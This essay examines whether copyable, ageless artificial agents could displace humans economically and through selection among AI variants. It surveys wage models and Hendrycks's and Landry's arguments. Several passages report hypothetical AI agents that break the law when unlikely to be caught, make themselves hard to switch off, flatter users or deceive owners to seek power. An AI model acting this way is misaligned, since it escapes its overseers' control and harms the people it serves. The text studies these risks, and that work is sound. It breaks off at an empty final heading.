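# Could Artificial People Who Never Age Displace Humanity? The Argument and the Case for Limiting AI Reproduction

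## The facility example and what it is meant to show

The facility example is a thought experiment with no known author. In it, a facility produces artificial humans who are as decent as the rest of us. They mostly keep their promises, look after their friends and feel bad when they hurt someone. But they do not age, and they can build more facilities like the one that made them. The example is used to test the argument that AI systems able to multiply would displace humanity even if none of them meant any harm, and that people should therefore limit AI reproduction.

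Displacement here means that humans lose most of their resources, income or political control to artificial agents. Extinction is the extreme case, but humans who survived in modest comfort, owning little and deciding nothing, would also count as displaced.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument is short:

1. The artificial people add to their numbers faster than humans do.
2. They need some of the things that humans need, and those things are in limited supply.
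3. Nothing stops the growth before the shared things run short.
4. So humans end up with a smaller and smaller share, until they have lost most of what they had.

Hostility is not on the list. A family of artificial people from the facility buys a house at the asking price, and another outbids a human couple for the house next door. The newcomers pay their electricity bills, start companies, hire people and vote. These acts are all legal and morally unobjectionable, and most are friendly. After enough of them, humans own very little and lose any vote on which they and the newcomers disagree.

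This makes the argument different from the more familiar worry about what an AI system might want. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, writes in the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that digital intelligences "never want to take control". If the four steps hold, a complete answer to that question would still leave humanity with a problem, because the people from the plant never wanted control.

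The argument depends heavily on step 3, "Nothing stops the growth." This step assumes that no law limits new plants, that the newcomers don't run short of some part only they need, and that they don't decide to hold back. The last assumption is open to doubt because the example stipulates that the newcomers are as decent as we are, and decent people who watched their neighbours being priced out of town might well build fewer plants. But being as decent as we are may not be enough, since humans have rarely kept their own numbers down for the sake of anyone else. Even if most newcomers held back, a minority who carried on building would be enough to keep the total rising.

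Step 4 also has a gap, because a smaller share of wealth can be a larger amount. If the newcomers' work makes the world ten times richer while the human share of wealth falls from 100% to 20%, humans end up with twice what they started with. This objection holds for goods that the newcomers can make more of, but not for land or for votes, where only the share matters.

To extend the facility example to AI, the argument must also show that AI systems that can be copied resemble the artificial people in the ways that matter, and that limiting their reproduction is the right response. But "artificial", "ageless" and "reproduction" all change meaning when the people in question are programs.

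### What the words mean for software

In the example, "artificial" means that the people have manufactured bodies. The software counterpart is a digital mind, which runs as a program and may have interests that matter morally. It could be an AI or an emulation of a particular human brain. The bioethicist Richard Gibson (2023) uses a narrower definition in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, an article on whether designers should let artificial minds live indefinitely. He sets aside uploaded human minds and cyborgs and considers only a new consciousness that arises from code. That suits his question, but a mind's origin makes little difference to displacement, since anyone with the hardware could copy an emulated brain as readily as an AI.

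The artificial people are ageless, meaning that time does not wear them out, but a fall or a bullet can still kill them. Gibson contrasts them with Tithonus, the Trojan prince to whom Zeus granted immortality but not youth, and who withered forever. Gibson thinks a well-designed artificial mind could be ageless because someone could replace its worn hardware, or the mind could move to an undamaged machine. He rules out complete immunity to death for anything subject to the second law of thermodynamics. People who call software "immortal" can sensibly mean, at most, that it is ageless.

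Agelessness isn't one of the four steps either, but it supports step 1, because a population that loses nobody to old age keeps nearly everyone it adds, while humans must have children just to keep their numbers steady. Gibson adds that if designers left all artificial minds ageless, their population could grow steadily and would draw on cobalt, silicon and electricity, which are already in heavy demand. Human institutions for sharing things out also developed on the assumption that the people using them die and make room for the next generation.

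However, artificial people who can live indefinitely won't necessarily do so. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2020) describes an economy in which operators constantly delete older digital minds and run newer, more productive ones on the same machines. These minds would have very short lives. The population could grow rapidly even if hardly any of them reached an old age, so the key factor is how fast new minds are created.

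People use the word "reproduction" for three activities, which causes a good deal of confusion. Authorised copying is people choosing to run more copies of an AI system, as every AI company does daily. Self-initiated copying is an AI system starting a working copy of itself without human approval, on hardware that humans built. Self-sufficient reproduction is artificial agents making copies of themselves, and also the chips, power and machines those copies need, without any human labour.

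The people from the plant practise self-sufficient reproduction, but the example applies to AI even before AI systems run their own mines and chip factories, because authorised copying is enough for step 1. Shulman and Bostrom describe explosive growth without assuming that any program copies itself on its own initiative. Software can be copied exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware to run it, and manufacturers can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime, until some other limit set in.

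The kind of copying does affect step 3, the claim that nothing stops the growth. If all copying is authorised, a human approves every copy and could refuse. Step 3 then assumes that people will find the profits too good to give up, or that no company or country will hold back while its rivals press on. With self-initiated copying, humans no longer approve each copy but still own the buildings and the power supply, so step 3 depends on whether they can find the copies and switch them off. Only with self-sufficient reproduction could growth continue after humans had withdrawn all their labour. A reader may reasonably accept the argument for one kind of copying and reject it for another.

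It is also unclear how to count copies. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person, or the same person running in one more place. The answer matters a great deal for voting but hardly at all for electricity, since two running copies use about twice the power of one either way.

### Mortal and immortal computation

To explain why anyone can copy a trained AI system but no one can copy a trained accountant, Hinton describes two ways of building a machine that learns.

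In a digital computer, the software is separate from the hardware. What an AI model has learned is stored as a long list of numbers, called its weights, and any suitable machine that loads those numbers will run exactly the same model. If one machine burns out, the model can still run on another, which is why Hinton calls such a model immortal. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, because every chip has to behave identically.

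The alternative is to give up on identical machines. A low-power analog device could learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain uses its own particular cells. What it learned would be useless on another device, whose circuits have different quirks. The knowledge is therefore lost when the hardware fails, which is why Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A younger device can slowly pick up some of what an older one knew by learning to mimic its outputs, roughly as a pupil learns from a teacher.

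Another advantage of digital models bears even more directly on growth. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People cannot share learning this way. For example, a thousand medical students could not each take one course and all graduate knowing the material from every course.

The facility example leaves open whether the artificial humans' minds are tied to their bodies, as ours are. If they are, each one leaves the plant knowing nothing and needs years of schooling, which slows growth considerably. A new copy of an AI starts work with everything the original knew, so in this one respect the argument is stronger for AI than the example suggests.

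Digital computation may not be the only way to build AI, though. *Mortal Computation* (2023), which develops mortal computation as a basis for machine intelligence modelled on biology, argues that AI with human-like generality may need hardware and software that cannot be separated. If so, a rogue program could not copy itself onto a rented server, and a company could not meet a surge in demand by loading the same weights onto more chips. This would weaken the argument but not defeat it, because a factory could still produce mortal machines by the million and train each one, much as in the original example. The paper also claims only that mortal computation may be necessary, and the AI systems in everyday use are digital.

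### Older stories of artificial offspring

The fear that artificial beings might multiply is much older than computers. Three well-known works each contain only part of the facility example.

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature asks Victor Frankenstein to make him a female companion and offers a fairly careful plan for coexistence with humans. The pair will leave for the wilds of South America and live on acorns and berries, and since their food is not human food, they will take nothing that humans want. Frankenstein agrees and begins work, but then worries that the couple might have children and "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", leaving the human species in constant danger. He also realises that the female could refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed, and he tears the unfinished body apart.

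Frankenstein's reasoning resembles the case for limiting AI reproduction. In both, the danger comes from the descendants, and the time to act is before the first of them exists. But Frankenstein's conclusion depends on assuming that the descendants will be devils, and ageing plays no part in his reasoning. His assumption isn't foolish, since the creature has already killed his young brother, but the facility example doesn't rely on it.

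The English writer Samuel Butler described displacement without malice much earlier. In June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. He suggested that humans were building their own successors, machines that would have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice" and would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. Butler thought humans might be better off that way. His machines do die, but never in every part at once, which is similar to Gibson's picture of a mind whose components someone keeps replacing.

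Butler also described how the machines would be copied. They needed humans to build, feed and repair them, and he expected this to continue until they had reproductive organs of their own. He says that the making of new machines will always stay in human hands, but a few lines later he allows that such organs may come, since human interest "lies in that direction". In the meantime, more people every day would spend their working lives tending machines. Humans authorise this copying, and it leads to their subjection without a rebellion. Butler leaves out scarcity. His machines don't crowd humans off the land or raise the price of anything, so humans lose their supremacy but still have enough to eat. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. The letter closes by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

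A literal factory appears in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920. It opened in Prague early in 1921 and appeared in English in 1923. In the play, a company on a remote island makes artificial workers out of a synthetic living substance. The workers eventually revolt, which is the part most people remember, and kill all of humanity except one builder.

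The first act contains a different story, though, which is much closer to the facility example. The managers boast that a robot replaces two and a half workmen, that its price has fallen from ten thousand dollars to a hundred and fifty in fifteen years, and that it costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. They say any factory that doesn't buy robots will go under. The builder objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed. The general manager agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be so plentiful that nobody will be poor. The robots at this stage have no ill will, or wishes of any kind. They compete with humans almost only for jobs, and that is already enough to deprive humans of their wages.

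Čapek's robots differ from the people in the example on both of their defining traits. The best of them last about twenty years, and they cannot have children. New robots come only from the factory, by a secret formula, and once the formula is lost the victorious robots face dying out. They depend on authorised copying and have killed the people who could authorise it. (The play relents at the last moment, with a robot couple who have become human enough to start again.)

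### Three answers

One answer to the facility example, displacement, holds that the four steps are sound, or nearly so, and that the loss to humans would be real, so people have reason to limit the growth before it starts. Another, coexistence, holds that artificial agents may become very numerous, but that trade, law or a difference in needs will leave humans with enough. Frankenstein's creature appeals to a difference in needs when he says he can live on acorns. Defenders of coexistence have to reject step 2 or step 3, or show that a shrinking share need not leave humans poor or powerless.

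The remaining answer is acceptable succession. On this view, humans would lose their place, but this would not be bad if their successors had good lives or were better than we are. Butler's machines, free of sin and shame, would be strong candidates.

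## Displacement by numbers alone

If the newcomers only grow in number and pay for what they use, whether they displace humans depends mostly on how their numbers grow and much less on whether they age.

### Four ways for a population to grow

The figures in these cases are illustrative, apart from the human population of roughly 8.3 billion.

1. A plant makes 1 million artificial people a year, and each of them lives for 80 years. After 80 years, deaths match the plant's output and the population levels off at 80 million, about 1% of the human total.
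2. The plant makes the same 1 million a year, but its people are ageless, and accidents kill 0.1% of them each year. The population grows until 0.1% of it equals 1 million, so it levels off at 1 billion. It takes about 700 years to get even halfway there.
3. Nobody from the plant ever dies. The population now has no ceiling, but it still grows by only 1 million a year, so it needs about 8,300 years to match the number of humans.
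4. There is no central plant. Instead, 10,000 ageless people each build one more every year, so their number doubles yearly. They reach about 10 million after ten years and pass 8.3 billion in about 20.

Although the people in the third case never die, they take longer than all of recorded history to match our numbers. Those in the fourth case do it within a generation, because everyone they build goes on to build more people.

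Shortening artificial people's lives would hardly help. If each lived for only three years and built one newcomer in each of those years, their population would still overtake humanity in about 22 years instead of 20. Starting with 100 people rather than 10,000 would add less than seven years. But fixing the plant's output would keep them from outnumbering humanity for thousands of years, even if they were immortal.

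The weak point of the fourth case is its doubling time. Twenty doublings would require about a million times as much hardware, and chip plants and robot factories might not be able to expand that quickly. But even a population that doubled only once a decade would match humanity in about 200 years.

### What agelessness adds

Agelessness affects who holds wealth and power more than it affects how many artificial people there are. An ageless saver can keep a fortune indefinitely, whereas a human fortune passes to heirs when its owner dies, if not before, and then governments tax it and the heirs spend some of it.

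An investment of $10,000 that earns 3% a year after inflation, with all returns reinvested, is worth about $44,000 after 50 years, a decent reward for a human near the end of life. After 300 years it is worth about $71 million. A human family could earn the same 3%, but if it lost half its fortune to taxes and free-spending heirs every 30 years, it would have only about $69,000 after 300 years.

In this example, humanity as a whole loses less than the family does, because some of what the family loses goes to other humans. And the ageless saver's share of total wealth grows only if the saver's fortune grows faster than everyone else's. If the fortune grows at 3% a year and total wealth grows at 2%, the saver's share multiplies by about 2.7 in a century and by about 130 in five centuries. That is a large change eventually, but it is slow enough to leave plenty of time to pass a wealth tax.

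Positions of power work in a similar way. A human judge appointed for life must eventually give up the seat, but an ageless judge with the 0.1% yearly accident risk from the second case would serve for 1,000 years on average. A few thousand ageless people could fill a country's senior posts and keep humans out of them without growing in number, as long as they got there first and nobody could remove them. However, fixed terms are an old remedy that would also limit how long an ageless president stays in office.

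### How copying pushes wages down

Growth in numbers harms humans mainly through the prices of things, and for most people the price that matters most is their wage.

Suppose a human earns $100 a day and needs $15 a day to live. A copy of an AI does the same job equally well and costs $3 a day for electricity and its share of the hardware. The copy's owner keeps $97 a day, so it is profitable to run more copies. As the copies compete for customers, pay for the work falls. At $15 a day the human can only just get by, but a copy still earns its owner $12, so the copying continues. It stops when pay reaches $3 a day, which is one fifth of what the human needs to live.

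The human can even keep the job, at $3 a day.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until incomes fall to the bare minimum. Workers still have some protection in his account, because if wages stay below what a human needs, people die or have fewer children, and the resulting labour shortage raises pay. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that this protection disappears once machines can do all the work. (He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task.) The lowest sustainable wage then depends on how much energy the machines need, which could be far less than a human needs. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion and add that older, less efficient digital minds couldn't live on such wages either.

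### Hanson's contract lawyer

In the example above, an owner makes the copies and keeps the profit. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) showed that wages could fall in the same way even if nobody owned the workers and they were free to refuse. The workers he wrote about were uploads, his word for emulations of particular human brains.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't much mind whether more people like her exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living on a contract lawyer's wages. The copy might even start out in debt for its own brain and body and still be glad to exist. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so the copying continues until wages have fallen to the lowest income at which she would still agree to be copied.

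Even if most uploads refused such an offer, Hanson thinks a few willing ones would have much the same effect, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep their wages high. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work. Jobs that need an ordinary body would last longer, so he expects janitors to be safer than programmers.

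He did not think people should try to prevent this. Total wealth would rise, and a human who owned a range of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and keep getting richer. He advised readers to diversify their savings in advance, and politicians to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them. But people whose only asset is their ability to work would lose nearly everything unless the government shared the tax revenue with them.

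### A model of the turning point

One objection to all this is that people have worried about machines taking their jobs for two centuries, and wages have mostly gone up. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), offers a model that explains both the past rise and a future fall. In its simplest form, the world's output Y is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is every other kind of capital, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U. Competition sets the wage at the amount that one more worker adds to output, which is αY/L.

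At first, machine workers cost too much to be worth building, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H. Wages therefore rise with output per person, and cheaper computers raise both by making human workers more productive.

But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a machine worker becomes as good an investment as an ordinary computer. From then on, investors build more machine workers whenever these earn a better return than ordinary computers, which keeps the two returns equal and ties wages to the price of computers. In his example, Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years, so wages do too. At that rate, a wage of $100 a day would fall below $15 in about five and a half years. Meanwhile, world output goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months.

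He also tried letting machines take over one type of job after another instead of all at once. Wages still rose and then fell, unless humans had an ever-growing advantage in the remaining jobs. But if customers insist on a human for some services, wages could again rise along with the economy. In every version, total human income can grow quickly if humans keep a fixed share of the capital.

### Losing the race for land and energy

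Humans may find it hard to keep that share. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2017) consider a case in which AI systems act on their own behalf and humans cannot own them. They describe a Malthusian race in which each side produces goods and uses them to make more of its own kind. AI systems keep improving at both. Humans fall behind in production, and also in reproduction, because the biology of raising a child changes very slowly while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

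Humans benefit at first. The artificial people mostly use materials such as silicon, which few humans want, and their work makes other goods cheaper. But as they multiply, they compete with humans for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most humans can pay. Korinek and Stiglitz do not expect mass starvation. Human numbers would fall if enough couples decided that homes and education were too expensive for them to afford two children.

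Humans would begin with an advantage because they already own the land and the energy sources. If they never sold, rising prices wouldn't hurt them. But Korinek and Stiglitz think people would be tempted to sell, partly because humans may be less patient than AI systems and partly because an AI that could earn more from a field could offer more for it. The ageless saver described earlier is the kind of buyer they have in mind, one who can wait until the owner needs the money.

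They therefore suggest limiting humans' right to sell such assets to AI systems, and giving humans permanent rights to a supply of energy or to an income that keeps pace with energy prices. This would create a human "reservation" in an economy run by AI. They acknowledge in a footnote that the plan only works if the AI systems respect human property rights.

### Whether full automation must lower wages

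Recent economic models disagree on parts of this argument, but they mostly accept that when AI and humans can do the same work, the two must cost about the same. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives this result for perfect substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) ties the wage to the rental price of AI and finds that both fall as AI accumulates, but only when AI and workers are highly substitutable.

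The disagreement is about how low the common price goes, which the economist Philip Trammell discusses in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a robot could do a day's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that electricity would be worth a great deal, and power companies could charge accordingly. So the robot wouldn't necessarily leave people unable to find work at a decent wage, although many people think it would. In the simplest model with perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where K is capital (robots included), L is human labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. The wage is then B, however many robots there are. Robots reliably lower wages only if the economy has decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the number of workers and machines less than doubles output because something else, such as land, is in short supply.

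Hanson built this assumption into his 2001 model. With his example figures, doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Trammell thinks the effect is weak at present, since only a small share of output goes to pay for natural resources. But he describes another way wages could fall, even without a shortage of land. If capital becomes very productive without people, its owners will move it out of the tools that human workers use and into fully automated production, and workers left without those tools, such as a driver without a truck, will earn little.

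In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He finds that they settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved into a zone without AGI and worked exactly as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, which can't happen if the economy already uses everyone efficiently. So their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as before.

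The proof applies to wages as a whole, so particular workers can still lose badly. It also assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if people in the zone have to bid against AI for land or energy, although he expects AI to increase the supply of both. The facility example assumes that the newcomers need some of the same scarce things we do, so the proof does not apply to it.

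The $15 and $3 in the earlier example are therefore misleading if we take them as fixed prices. With billions of copies competing for electricity, a copy might cost $30 a day to run, and pay would then stay higher too. The example depends on a human using five times as much of the scarce resource as a copy does. A wage that just supports one copy will then cover one fifth of a human's needs at any price level. So the threat to wages comes from humans' greater needs together with a shortage that growth can't relieve, and there may be no such shortage for a long time.

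Barnett thinks human wages will eventually fall below subsistence. AI may speed up invention so much that wages rise for many years, but productivity cannot keep growing at a steady rate forever. Even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy become the limits again. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling this low within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, does not rule this out, because it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. He adds that low wages need not mean poverty, since people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

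### Why a rich society might not breed to the limit

The argument so far assumes that the newcomers multiply whenever they can afford to. Malthus expected humans to do the same, but as countries grew richer over the last two centuries, families got smaller, and some populations are now shrinking. The artificial people from the facility are supposed to be much like us, so they might want interesting work, good friends and one or two descendants. In that case, growth would stop well before the land ran out.

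This is a good objection to the facility example, but it is weaker when applied to AI. Human birth rates reflect what parents want, and children are expensive for about two decades. A company that runs 10,000 more copies of a model adds workers who bring in money from the first day. As long as people authorise the copying, the number of copies depends on profit and has little to do with the reasons couples stop at two children.

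The other reply is that average behaviour matters less than it seems. Hanson regards falling birth rates as a temporary aberration and mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America whose families averaged nine children for a century. Ten thousand people with families that size would outnumber today's humanity in about nine generations, if all their descendants did the same. They might not, because children don't always share their parents' views on family size, and nine generations is a long time for a custom to survive.

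Neither obstacle is as serious for copies. A copy begins with the same values as the original, and a generation can be very short. Suppose there are 10 million artificial people, and 99.9% of them never copy themselves. The other 10,000, the same number as in the fourth growth case, would outnumber humanity in about 20 years if their population doubled every year.

They would still need somewhere to run and someone to sell them the hardware. Hanson's uploads, for example, cannot multiply without lenders. The cautious majority could therefore refuse to lend, or vote for a limit on copying and enforce it.

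## Displacement by selection among copies

The cautious majority in the last example could see who was multiplying, but displacement can also happen more slowly, without anyone setting out to multiply. Suppose everyone from the facility is kind and tries to build people like themselves. The copies will still differ slightly, and some of the differences will affect how many further copies each one makes. After enough generations, most of the population will descend from the variants that spread best, which may not be the kind ones.

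This process is selection, and it threatens the newcomers' good character, the one feature of the example that seemed to protect humans.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that together produce natural selection:

1. Individuals vary.
2. Offspring inherit some of the variation, so they tend to resemble their parents.
3. Some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves.

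Programs can meet these conditions as well as animals can. Suppose a company has room on its machines for 1 million copies of an AI model. At first, 990,000 are the original version and 10,000 are a variant that copies 10% faster per generation, so it leaves 11 copies for every 10 that an original leaves. The machines are full, so each generation replaces the one before. The ratio of variants to originals starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. After n generations it is

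(1/99) × 1.1^n

The variant makes up 99% of the population when this ratio reaches 99. This happens when 1.1^n equals 99 × 99, or 9,801, which takes about 96 generations. The variant and the original are equally common after about 48.

At 25 years per human generation, 96 generations would take 2,400 years, but they take about three months if the company replaces its copies every day. Starting from a single variant among a million copies would only double the number of generations, to about 193, provided nobody happened to delete that variant early on.

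The same arithmetic applies whether the variant spreads because it costs less to run, flatters its users, or never tells anyone that they could manage with fewer copies.

Biologists have a general formula for this, the Price equation:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is some trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures changes to the trait during copying, averaged over the population. In the example, z is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. Copying is perfect, so the second term is zero, and the first generation raises the variant's share from 1% to just under 1.1%.

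A population of ageless people could change in a similar way even if it stopped building new members. Suppose half of them are careful and lose 0.1% to accidents each year, while the other half are reckless and lose 1%. After 500 years, about 99% of the survivors will be careful. Some biologists would call this evolution too, and *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* offers simulations as a proof of concept. Similarly, AI systems that their owners find hard to switch off could become a growing share of those still running.

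### Bostrom on what competition might remove

Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to humanity's descendants in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He assumes that future minds can copy and redesign themselves, that they compete for resources, and that no authority regulates the competition. He also assumes that much of what people value, such as humour, music and play, takes time and energy. These pastimes may have lasted because they helped our ancestors impress mates and allies, and a population of programs might have no such use for them.

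In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the minds that outcompete the others are conscious but do nothing except work. In the other, uploads hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the economy is very productive but nobody in it is conscious. He presents both as possibilities rather than forecasts.

Artificial people can lose this competition too. Once wages have fallen to the cost of running a mind, one that spends a tenth of its day on music can't pay its own electricity bill, however decent it is. Bostrom proposes a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. It could tax or restrict the minds that gave up everything for growth. He thinks anything weaker would leave some competitors outside the rules.

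### Hendrycks on companies and their agents

Bostrom describes competition among minds that act for themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI systems that companies and armies choose. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

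Hendrycks supports the first premise by going through Lewontin's conditions. Customers will want different agents for different jobs, so there will be variation. Engineers base new models on old ones, which gives inheritance. The Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble each other, so he counts even a model trained from scratch as inheriting from its predecessor if engineers reuse the predecessor's design and data. And some models will sell better than others, so they will differ in fitness.

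He illustrates the second premise mainly with two companies. One tells its agents never to break the law, and the other tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents may rarely break the law, but they can when it is advantageous, so on average they do better. In another case, one AI is easy to deactivate and a second is so involved in daily operations that deactivating it would be inconvenient. When someone has to cut costs, they will deactivate the easy one first.

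Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a human jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent systems which happen to be harder to understand. This usage is broad enough to include the spreadsheets that put bookkeepers out of work.

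This broad sense is enough for displacement, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But Hendrycks also warns of agents that deceive their owners and seek power, and job losses alone don't establish that. He supports this warning mostly with hypothetical cases and comparisons with animals, such as cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young.

He considers whether selection might instead favour cooperation, as it sometimes does in nature, but doubts that this cooperation would extend to humans. Selfish people still need other people to get things done, whereas AIs may eventually not need them. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg are more open to a partnership. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they suggest that humans and AI could one day form a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes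 once fused to produce complex cells. They acknowledge that this is speculative. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, since one of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which has lost nearly all its genes and can't live outside the cell.

### Landry and Ellen on what machinery needs

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen make a far stronger claim. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, says that long-term alignment of AGI from outside is "strictly impossible" and that any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth.

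Their argument is known as substrate-needs convergence, a substrate being the physical material that a system is made of. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts it with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek power and protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence starts from a system's goals. Substrate-needs convergence starts from selection among its parts, and would apply whatever its goals were. It has roughly four premises:

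1. A self-sufficient machine society consists of an enormous number of parts, which it must keep repairing and replacing.
2. Parts whose side effects help such parts to persist or multiply become more common.
3. Machinery needs different conditions from living things. Making chips, for example, takes extreme heat, and finished chips run best in extreme cold.
4. No control system can foresee and correct all the side effects of so many parts.

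Landry and Ellen conclude that the machines' surroundings would drift towards what the machines need, until humans could not survive there.

The drift is plausible. Human factories already change rivers and air in ways that help production but harm wildlife. The fourth premise is much less secure, because a control system can keep the total effect within safe limits without correcting every side effect. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without tracking each draught. Machines that valued living things might also resist the pressure for a very long time, as some human societies have refused to eat cattle even when food was short.

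Whether a safeguard is likely to fail eventually depends on how its risk of failure changes. If it has a 1% chance of failing in every century, it will probably have failed within about 7,000 years. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each century as the machines get better at maintaining the safeguard, the chance that it ever fails is about 2%. Landry and Ellen could reply that any safeguard fails eventually, even one that lasts a very long time, but they would need a reason why the risk could not shrink in this way, and selection pushing in one direction isn't such a reason.

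### Whether exact copying would prevent it

Unlike living things, software can avoid mutations almost entirely. Before running a new copy, a program can calculate a 256-bit fingerprint of the copy's weights and compare it with the original's. About one in 10^77 random errors would go undetected. If no new variants arise, selection seems to have nothing to act on.

Error checks rule out one source of variation and let AI designers keep a design fixed, which no animal can do. But they don't stop selection among variants that already exist. Every copy in the 96-generation example was perfect, and perfect copying let the faster variant keep its advantage. Error checks would prevent selection only if everyone ran the same model with the same instructions and memories.

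In practice, people create variation on purpose. Developers release new versions, customers retrain models for their own work, and agents collect notes that affect their later behavior. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a beneficial random mutation.

Digital checks also do little against Landry and Ellen's argument, which concerns pipes, chips and factories as much as files.

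### Selection by breeders

A more serious objection is that people decide which AI systems survive. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfish AI follows. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. As intelligent planners take more control of it, it looks less like evolution in the wild. The process that turned wolves into dogs meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet dogs mostly do as they are told, because for thousands of years people chose which ones would breed.

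Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that AI systems are just as domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers push for systems that are obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of being annoying. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and they are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control.

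The chess programs are weaker evidence than the dogs because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, so it could hardly escape control, whatever its goals.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further and objects to any comparison with evolution. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that people who build a system have a different kind of responsibility for it than anyone has for true evolution. That is a good reason not to blame evolution for a company's decisions, but it doesn't show that the company can predict where thousands of such decisions, by different people, will lead.

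*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), uses the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

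Tierra, an artificial world from the early 1990s, was a small ecosystem of short programs that copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that nobody had designed or wanted soon appeared. They had no copying instructions of their own and used those of neighbouring programs.

In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three authors reply that breeders choose farm animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect who is in charge. People will choose AI systems for their intelligence, and superior intelligence allows humans to control animals. Boudry answers that ability is not the same as motive. He is right, but someone who breeds for ability needs confidence about motives, which has to come from testing.

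The two sides disagree most usefully about testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that tests of complex AI will be "phenotypic", meaning that they examine what a system does, not what produces the behaviour. Such tests are poor at finding rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the system 100 million tasks a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day.

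Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still succeeded. But breeders could tolerate mistakes, because when one dog turned on its owner, a million others did not do the same at once. Their success shows that people can breed for docility without understanding how it works, but not that they can get the failure rate close enough to zero.

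### Buyers as breeders

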